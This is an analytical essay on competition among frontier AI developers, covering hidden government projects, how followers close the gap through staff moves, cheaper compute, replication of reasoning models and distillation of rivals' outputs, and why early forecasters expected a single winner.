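| A 5% public stake | Mostly private owners | The company | No |
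| Claiming the chips for a state project | Private owners | The government | Yes |
| A merger of the leading developers under government direction | Shared | The government | Yes |

Everything that has happened so far falls in the first three rows, and the action in the second was only threatened. Aschenbrenner's forecast is harder to place. He said the project might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or a joint venture that was "functionally a project of the national security state". Only the joint venture would count as a government project, but the wording is loose enough that somebody could declare the forecast correct in 2028 because of a few large defence contracts. A fairer test is whether the leading companies have combined their frontier work under government direction.

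Debate over whether a government takeover would be a good idea affects how likely one is. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call for public ownership if investors lose interest, so that the models serve democratic values. Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that investors have not lost interest. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control and that the government should resist the current ones. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews with specialists, examines how a national project could work and warns that it would be hard to set up and secure.

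The practical objection seems stronger than the political ones. As jhallard points out, much of what a developer knows is tacit, held in the habits and judgement of its staff rather than in any file. A government could seize the weights of the best model and still be unable to train the next one if enough researchers quit. With a competitor two months behind, it wouldn't take many resignations to lose the lead. Proof that Chinese spies had copied a leading model could still change minds in Washington quickly, and Aschenbrenner thought such a discovery was fairly likely to be what triggered the project.

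### Could a secret project exist?

Perhaps a state project already leads and nobody outside it knows. It would need chips, electricity and researchers, and each of these leaves traces.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which is probably smaller because the untraced chips probably have many different owners.

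Running at full speed, 100,000 chips as fast as the Nvidia H100 could repeat the training of DeepSeek V4 Pro in just over a day and that of Grok 4 in 58 days. Real training runs are slower, perhaps by half or more, but a hidden government project of this size could still keep up with the open-weight developers fairly easily. To lead, it would also need chips for the many experiments that come before a final training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that spending on that scale might leave a substantial money trail.

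Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 100 megawatts. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on buildings of that size. At a tenth of that power, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose software found every larger data centre in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. It applies to buildings that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even 100,000 chips, though with difficulty.

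*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers some extreme ways to hide a large data centre. One on the seabed might be impossible to find once it was running, but satellites would probably spot the ships laying its power cables. One in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the construction as mining.

Missing people may be harder to explain than missing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The war could at least explain why physicists had disappeared. If fifty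 well-known AI researchers left their companies in the same year and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would start asking questions within weeks.

A separate secret project in the lead therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller one could well exist. A government could avoid most of these traces by working inside a company that already had the chips, power supply and staff. Satellites would show only a data centre that everybody knew about. The main risks of exposure would be leaks, whistleblowers and foreign spies, which *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists among the common objections to the idea that a company could hide such work. The project would start with only its host's existing lead, which for the leading American companies is usually about two months.

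## How do followers catch up within months?

Unlike the leader, a follower starts out knowing that the goal is reachable, and it can hire people who have already reached it and buy newer chips. Many followers also train their models on the answers of the leader's models, a practice called distillation, which American security agencies consider the core of Chinese developers' strategy. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but costs are falling so fast that many followers would probably be within about a year of the leaders even without it.

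### Knowing that something works

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers came to have models like GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later but kept it private until December 2021, so GPT-3's real lead was shorter than the 18 months the public record suggests. Meta took 23 months to produce a deliberate copy, OPT-175B, which it let approved researchers download.

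| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

OpenAI and Meta each spent roughly three-quarters of their total on experiments and failed runs, so knowing what it was trying to build didn't spare Meta much trial and error. Meta saved money mainly because each run was cheaper. Its Nvidia A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s used for GPT-3, and more of the software it needed was free by then.

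DeepMind and Google already had the money, engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that they lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be and how predictably it would improve with size. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up its imitators more than anything else did. He estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, anyone else would have taken another six months to discover the same abilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months.

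Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains why companies published so much in those years. Talented researchers want to show future employers what they can do, so a company that forbids publishing finds it harder to hire them. Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. He worried that the leader in such a tight race could not pause for safety work without losing its lead.

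He also thought openness could help small groups. A team ten times as large as another is more than ten times as likely to win when every team has to discover everything for itself, but only about ten times as likely when all teams share the same ideas and only one insight is missing.

The leaders have since become far more secretive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about these for GPT-4 in 2023. Even so, competitors took much less time to match o1 than to match GPT-4. One reason may be that a company that hides its methods still has to show customers what its model can do, which is the information DeepMind lacked in 2020.

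### Staff who change companies

Papers rarely list the hundreds of small decisions that keep a large training run from failing, so a follower needs a few people who have done it before. Cottier estimated that with about $10 million for computing, a developer could have replicated GPT-3 with around four people who together had two years' experience training models of at least a billion parameters. A developer with only $2 million could not have afforded many mistakes, and would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

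By that estimate, a new company can get most of the know-how it needs from a handful of people who quit their jobs at an existing one. Anthropic's founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that better methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

Ideas also spread when nobody resigns. According to Lambert, people in Silicon Valley accept that staff will chat with friends about the latest technical secrets of their models. Nobody records these conversations, so their effect is hard to measure. Such talk should help companies in the same city most. That fits the fact that the American leaders are closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese competitors, but unequal computing power would produce the same pattern.

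### Chips, customers and investors

Chip makers and cloud companies sell to almost anybody who can pay, including their competitors. Anthropic, for example, gets computing power from Google and has also made a computing deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI. These sales make commercial sense because the seller earns money even when customers choose a rival's model.

Customers and investors have also paid for several developers at once. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, and they judge that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought in this revenue. Customers can choose a cheaper model that is good enough for a task, even if it isn't the best. For example, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, handles 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service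 for programmers handled at the end of March. But open-weight developers receive only part of what customers spend on their models, since anyone can host them.

The United States restricts exports of its best chips, so several Chinese developers have rented them in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of this overseas computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects to need a year or more for each if it loses its overseas computing entirely. If the leaders kept their pace, that delay alone could add several months to Moonshot's lag.

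### Why last year's capability gets cheaper

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a system that recognised 93% of the images in a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues explain such falls with two functions. One converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The other converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better:

performance = *f*<sub>algorithms</sub>(*f*<sub>hardware</sub>(money spent))

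An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect increases the performance a given budget buys, which helps the largest spender too.

Suppose that a new capability costs $1 billion to train today and that efficiency grows tenfold every two years. The table shows what three fixed budgets buy, measured by what the same training would cost today, in millions of dollars. A developer gets the capability when its number reaches 1,000.

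| Budget | Today | In 2 years | In 4 years | In 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, $1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Smaller company, $100 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| University group, $1 million | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The smaller company gets the capability after two years and the university group after six. But the leader can always train on ten times as much as the smaller company, so it keeps reaching new capabilities first. The model therefore predicts both rapid spread and a lasting lead, which is roughly what happened between 2023 and 2026.

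The lag in years depends on how many times larger the leader's budget is, *r*, and on how many times efficiency grows each year, *g*:

lag = log *r* / log *g*

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and that the computing power image-recognition algorithms need halves every nine months. Together these estimates make *g* about 3.6, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by 22 months.

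That is far longer than the lags of 2026, but budgets have not stayed fixed. If both developers quadruple their spending every year, as Anthropic has, the follower only has to match what the leader could do earlier, when its budget was much smaller. Replacing *g* with 3.6 × 4 cuts the lag to about ten months. Roodman's estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year brings it down to seven months, the same as Epoch AI's long-run average for Chinese models. The exact match is luck, since nobody knows how fast Chinese budgets have grown, and distillation may account for some of the fall in prices. But by this calculation, a developer with a tenth of the money could be months behind, instead of years, without training on anybody else's answers.

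The model assumes that everybody benefits equally from better methods, but the leaders keep some of theirs secret and a few design their own chips. It also assumes that more performance is always worth having, but some tasks have a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and followers catch up completely on tasks like that. In trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, the side with slightly better AI can take most of the winnings.

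### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and outlined how it worked. The company had trained the model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI's charts showed that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. On the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the full o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't reveal the model's size, the training tasks or how it set the rewards, and it showed users only summaries of the reasoning.

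So DeepSeek knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but still had to find a recipe. It already had a strong language model, DeepSeek-V3, and a reinforcement learning method that it had published in February 2024. The method gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, collects a group of attempts and compares each attempt with the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

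Suppose one of four attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. This saves compute because it doesn't need a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing.

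DeepSeek first applied this to V3 with no worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME and learned by itself to write longer solutions. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. So for R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. It also described two methods it failed to get working, which could save other developers from spending money on them.

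DeepSeek released a preview of R1 ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and R1 itself on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's December version of o1, though it was weaker on Epoch AI's broader index. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 in computing on 512 chips. Adding the $5.6 million for V3's final training run gives a total of about $5.9 million.

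OpenAI and DeepSeek disagree about how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation. In February 2026, according to Just Security, it told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages containing text generated by those models.

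DeepSeek's denial is fairly plausible for the central step, reinforcement learning. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to copy, and R1-Zero's rewards came from checking answers. Moonshot described similar results with reinforcement learning the same week R1 was released, and other researchers soon reproduced the effect in small models. But distilled answers could have improved V3 or the examples R1 was first trained on. Outsiders can't check this, because DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data.

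### Training on a rival's answers

In its simplest form, distillation means asking a strong model many questions and training a weaker one to give the same answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

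Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using two subtler methods. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which would partly get around a developer's decision to hide its model's reasoning. It also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

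Lambert thinks distillation matters less now that models learn more from their own attempts than from a teacher model. That seems right for copying a stronger model's answers, but less so for this second use. A model learning from its own attempts still needs tasks and a way to grade those attempts, and a rival's stronger model can supply both.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Anthropic says that distillers use resellers who spread requests over many fake accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls do not cover distillation.

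In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

By September the figures were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them for periods of different lengths, so the last column below gives them as daily rates.

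| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These numbers don't show how much each company gained. Moonshot had about a sixth as many exchanges as Alibaba over the same three months, yet its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model at the start of December. The 10,750 examples from Shanghai suggest that quality can matter more than quantity. Anthropic also has a stake in this, because it competes with these companies and supports stricter export controls.

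### How much does distillation narrow the gap?

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice. None of them estimated how many months distillation had taken off the gap.

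OpenAI, Anthropic and Google match one another's models within about two months. Distillation can't easily explain this, because each company regularly beats the other two, and copying a model's answers is a poor way to surpass it. The leaders therefore have other ways of catching up, and Chinese developers can use most of these methods too, though with far less computing power.

The leaders' efforts to block distillation are a better test of how much it matters. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new limits on computing could delay the model until early 2027 or later. This is the most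 direct evidence that distillation matters, but the source is anonymous, and the effects of the safeguards and the computing limits are hard to separate.

On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design made it as good as models three or four times the size. Other Chinese developers have switched to distilling Google's Gemini, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. If Google blocks them as well, it will be clearer whether distillation is the main reason for the short lag. If it is, Chinese models should then fall steadily further behind during 2027.

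Distillation may also narrow the gap on tests more than in practice. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This would fit Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models struggled with its staff's real work, but tuning to public benchmarks could also explain that finding.

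### Open-weight models as a starting point

A developer that downloads an open-weight model can skip the most expensive stage of training and spend its money on improving the model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an explanation popular among people who follow Chinese AI, that DeepSeek publishes a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese developers close the remaining gap with further training. This account is second-hand and probably oversimplified, since Moonshot and Z.ai also train large models of their own. But it would help explain why, in the spring of 2026, the leading Chinese models were much closer to one another than to the American ones, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* observes.

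Chinese developers also share their methods more freely. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, finds that most of them publish details of their models and that this openness speeds up their work. Lambert thinks good ideas become standard faster this way than through Silicon Valley's private conversations.

Americans benefit as well. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Thinking Machines, Murati's company, trained its model Inkling from scratch but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for part of the later training. This was also distillation, but Thinking Machines did it legally.

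By using an open-weight model, a developer can reach only that model's level, which is already months behind the most advanced models. Going further takes new data, new methods and a lot of computing power.

### What holds followers back

The followers' largest disadvantage is computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Lambert admits that he and many other experts expected this to open a wider gap than it has. He tentatively suggests that performance rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal step forward takes ten times as much computing power as the last. A developer with a tenth of the computing power would then be one step behind, however large the budgets become.

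Leaders can also limit what followers see. Outsiders can't distill a model that stays inside the company, and its abilities don't show competitors what is possible. Restricting access seems to help even with models that some customers can use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of misuse and describes only one case, an instance of distillation, that involved the company's strongest model families, Fable and Mythos. But a company that withholds a model gives up the income from selling it, and with a competitor about two months behind, customers would not have to wait long for an alternative.

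Chinese developers may share less of their work with one another. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. A company that nearly catches up with the leading developers has more to lose by giving its work away, particularly if it needs income to pay for chips. If DeepSeek also withheld the weights of its next base model, smaller Chinese developers would have to find another open model or pay for the most expensive stage of training themselves.

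## Why was the competition so often misjudged?

Most of the serious mistakes arose because few people foresaw how much customers and investors would pay for AI that was still well short of the final breakthrough. That money has kept several companies near the front. People who ran AI companies misjudged the competition as badly as scenario writers did, sometimes expecting too much of it and sometimes too little.

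There are at least six possible explanations. Each implies that a particular group of people would have misjudged the competition, so it can be tested by checking whether that group did.

| Explanation | Who should have been wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Writers expected a few insights, not costly scaling | People who thought computing power mattered little |
| 2. They reasoned from nuclear weapons | People who compared AI to the atomic bomb |
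| 3. They expected no profitable product before the final breakthrough | People who thought AI developers would live on donations, public money or a rich parent company |
| 4. They projected the field of their day | Anyone writing while one developer seemed far ahead |
| 5. One actor makes a simpler story or worst case | Storytellers and cautious planners, but not general forecasters |
| 6. Fear of a single winner created rivals | Nobody at first, because the forecast was reasonable until people acted on it |

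### A few insights or a lot of computing power

Yudkowsky thought a small team could win because he expected a few insights to be enough. OpenAI's founders began with a similar belief, and their emails show how they gave it up. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, many of which became public when Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, sued Altman.

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build human-level AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that producing them depended more on top people than on huge computer clusters. By June 2017 he thought 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In the past, a large cluster could run many experiments at once but couldn't make any one of them much bigger, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google. Then several groups worked out how to spread one experiment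 over hundreds of processors. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed had grown 10 to 100 times. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips, and he thought Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000.

OpenAI's founders still misjudged the competition after they dropped the belief in insights, which suggests that this belief was not the main problem. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk that computing power was necessary for human-level AI and possibly sufficient. He concluded that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, because Google could copy any published algorithm almost immediately and run it on a larger scale. People could imagine a tiny team winning if they believed in insights, or Google winning if they believed in computing power, but neither belief led them to expect several close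 competitors.

Sutskever's own cost estimate suggests they had overlooked how many companies could afford to compete with Google. In July 2017 he told Musk, in an email that OpenAI later published, that there was reason to think less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for human-level AI. Many large companies could have paid that, so Google would have ended up alone only if the others had seen no good reason to.

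### Who would pay

OpenAI began as a non-profit. It reports that it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (OpenAI, 2024). Karpathy put DeepMind's running costs for 2016 at about $250 million, excluding computing, and Google's parent company made around $20 billion in profit that year. OpenAI's founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

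Karpathy considered having OpenAI sell a product, but he thought that building one from scratch would take attention away from research and might never bring in enough money to catch up with Google. His best idea was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for the research with profits from self-driving cars. He could see no other way to reach Google's scale of funding within a decade, and Musk agreed. Eight and a half years later, Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year, mostly by selling access to its models.

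Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* describes a panel of experts who doubted that private industry would build AGI, because shareholders want returns too soon. They wanted governments to pay for the early work until start-ups could take over the most promising approaches.

Some insiders anticipated part of what happened. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, told Musk in January 2018 that the people he was talking to were somewhat interested in donating and very interested in investing. By March, Altman was designing a plan for four or five large companies to invest, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in.

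Suppliers had their own reasons to help. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, hoping to attract developers to its cloud service. The original terms also required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, but Microsoft dropped them after Musk said they made him feel nauseous. A company that sells computing can gain from a new AI developer even if that developer never gets ahead. OpenAI's founders therefore knew that investors and suppliers might help fund them, but they badly underestimated how much money would come from customers.

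### Dozens of projects, few contenders

Google was ahead in the 2010s, and people based their predictions on that lead. On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while the next institutions, all universities, had 20 to 30 each. Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders 42 minutes later that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, so the count was a poor measure of its work.

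There were many other projects at the time. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 that were trying to build AI able to reason across a wide range of subjects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, with a presence in 37 countries. The later survey used more sources and raised the 2017 count to 70, so the number of projects had hardly grown in between.

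Most people ignored nearly all of these projects because they were tiny. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated 30 of the 72 as small, meaning roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 as having about 5 to 15. Some were one person's hobby. Only four were large, with about 50 staff or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two projects in Lausanne that were trying to simulate the brain. Ignoring the other 68 was mostly reasonable, since none of them has gone on to build the most advanced AI.

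But the surveys were also a poor guide to future competitors because they left out groups working on deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models, unless a group explicitly said it was aiming for general AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that there were too many such groups to examine one by one, and warned that the field would look very different if general AI came from deep learning. Under their criteria, Google Brain counted as narrow AI, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer three years earlier.

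| Developer in 2026 | Place in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One of the four largest projects |
| Google | DeepMind among the four largest; Google Brain classed as narrow AI |
| Anthropic | Did not exist yet |
| Meta | One Facebook project, medium-sized at most |
| Amazon | Searched carefully, with no general AI project found |
| Alibaba | Searched carefully, with no general AI project found |
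| Z.ai | Not listed, though it started in 2019 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Did not exist yet |

The new competitors were rich companies that had not announced a goal of building advanced AI, and start-ups, several of them founded by people who had worked for the leading developers. This supports the fourth explanation, because anyone who based a forecast on the declared projects would have missed most of these competitors.

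The same surveys also show signs of the first and third explanations. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that general AI could come from anywhere with enough research talent and "modest computing resources". They found only hints that long-term work on general AI could make money in the short term, and only 3 of the 45 projects at for-profit companies had profit as a stated goal.

Still, the fourth explanation doesn't apply to everyone. Yudkowsky argued with Hanson in 2008, two years before DeepMind existed, so he had no runaway leader to project forward. Kokotajlo did start from the field as it stood in 2021, but this helped his forecast because several companies already had large models.

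### Bombs, stories and worst cases

OpenAI's founders had the atomic bomb in mind. In the May 2015 email that led to the company, Altman asked Musk whether it would be good to start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In July 2017 Brockman outlined a path from a non-profit to a company and then to a government project, with question marks in place of a date for the government project.

But the comparison with the atomic bomb does not seem to have misled the older writers much about the number of competitors. Altman's Manhattan Project was to start with seven to ten people in a spare building in California, so he probably meant a gathering of talent more than a state monopoly. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody really won the race to develop electricity, cars or computers, and that every developed country now has all three. Anyone reasoning from the bomb should have expected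 a sharp finish with one winner. Yet Bostrom, who used nuclear history most systematically, derived lags of months to years from it, and those have held up. Nor did a government win in any of the twelve older texts. The comparison misled people more about who would own AI and how secret the work would be.

The fifth explanation fits the stories well, since Cotra and Karnofsky both said they had used one company for simplicity. Writers also kept doing this after it became obvious that there were many developers. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain and puts its American rivals three to nine months behind, although the real leaders were already closer together than that.

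Planning for the worst has a similar effect. In February 2016 Musk wrote that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In the same email he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a true thinking machine would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Overestimating competitors may be sensible when running a company, but a forecast that does so will exaggerate the leader's chances. Safety researchers have a comparable reason to study a single winner, even if that outcome is unlikely, because a safety plan that depends on several developers keeping one another in check fails completely if one of them pulls far ahead.

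People who wrote for these reasons weren't necessarily wrong about anything, so the fifth explanation accounts for much of the apparent mismatch between old scenarios and the present, but few actual errors.

### Rivals founded out of fear

The clearest evidence for the sixth explanation is the founding of OpenAI. Altman told Musk in 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Nine months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. According to a reader's comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, OpenAI would not have launched without Musk, who feared what Google's co-founder Larry Page would do with advanced AI. The reader thought OpenAI's launch greatly sped up a race in which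 DeepMind had faced no real competition.

Older writing on AI risk also helped bring about competing projects. Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog the following year. Yudkowsky had argued more forcefully than any other writer that one project might get far ahead. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

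The same fear then divided OpenAI's founders. In September 2017, while they were discussing a for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". He agreed that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but objected that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk left the following February. According to OpenAI, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.

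He eventually did so with xAI, in 2023. That April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would try to create a third option alongside Google and OpenAI, though he was starting very late. The company's launch announcement in July stated a different goal, to understand the true nature of the universe. Fear of a single winner was probably one of his motives, but by then he also had a long quarrel with Altman and knew that chatbots attracted huge numbers of users.

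Anthropic fits the explanation less well. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded the company with several colleagues. When it announced its first funding of $124 million in May 2021, it talked about building reliable and steerable AI systems. Amodei later said in an interview that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led the investment, had long worried about dangerous AI. So the founders and their backers seem to have feared careless development more than a single winner. But Anthropic would hardly have started as it did without OpenAI, where its founders gained experience with very large models.

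### How a forecast can defeat itself

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a public prediction can prevent what it predicts. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialists spread the idea, workers organised partly because of it, and their unions bargained for better pay. A forecast can fail in this way only if people believe it, dislike the outcome and have the means to prevent it.

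A made-up example shows why such forecasts are hard to judge afterwards. Suppose that one developer would have an 80% chance of getting far ahead if nobody expected it to. The more people expect it, the more money they put into rivals, and the chance falls:

chance of a lone leader = 0.8 × (1 − 0.75 × *b*)

where *b* is the probability that people give to a lone leader. If everyone believes the original 80%, the real chance drops to 32%. If they believe 32%, they relax, and it rises to about 61%. Only a forecast of 50% comes out right once people have acted on it. The forecaster who said 80% looks foolish when several rivals appear, but may have understood the situation perfectly well.

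Musk's 2015 fears might be an example of this. It depends on whether similar rivals would have appeared anyway, and three kinds of evidence bear on that question.

Others were developing large language models independently of OpenAI, but the closest of them, the DeepMind team behind Gopher, belonged to Google. Without OpenAI, the technology would probably have come somewhat later, and from the company that OpenAI's founders feared. Google might also have kept it to itself for longer, as it did with Gopher and GLaM. This suggests that the founders' fear of Google changed the competition.

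A second kind of evidence is whether companies with other motives came close to matching the leading developers. Cohere and Z.ai started in 2019, before GPT-3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed models in 2024. None of these companies has taken a clear lead, and all learned from OpenAI's successes, so they show only that some competition would have appeared.

The third is whether the rivals' backers would have invested in AI in any case. In June 2019 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in large-scale machine learning, which he estimated at several years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. Scott's worry was an ordinary commercial one, and without OpenAI the money might well have gone to another laboratory or to Microsoft's own researchers.

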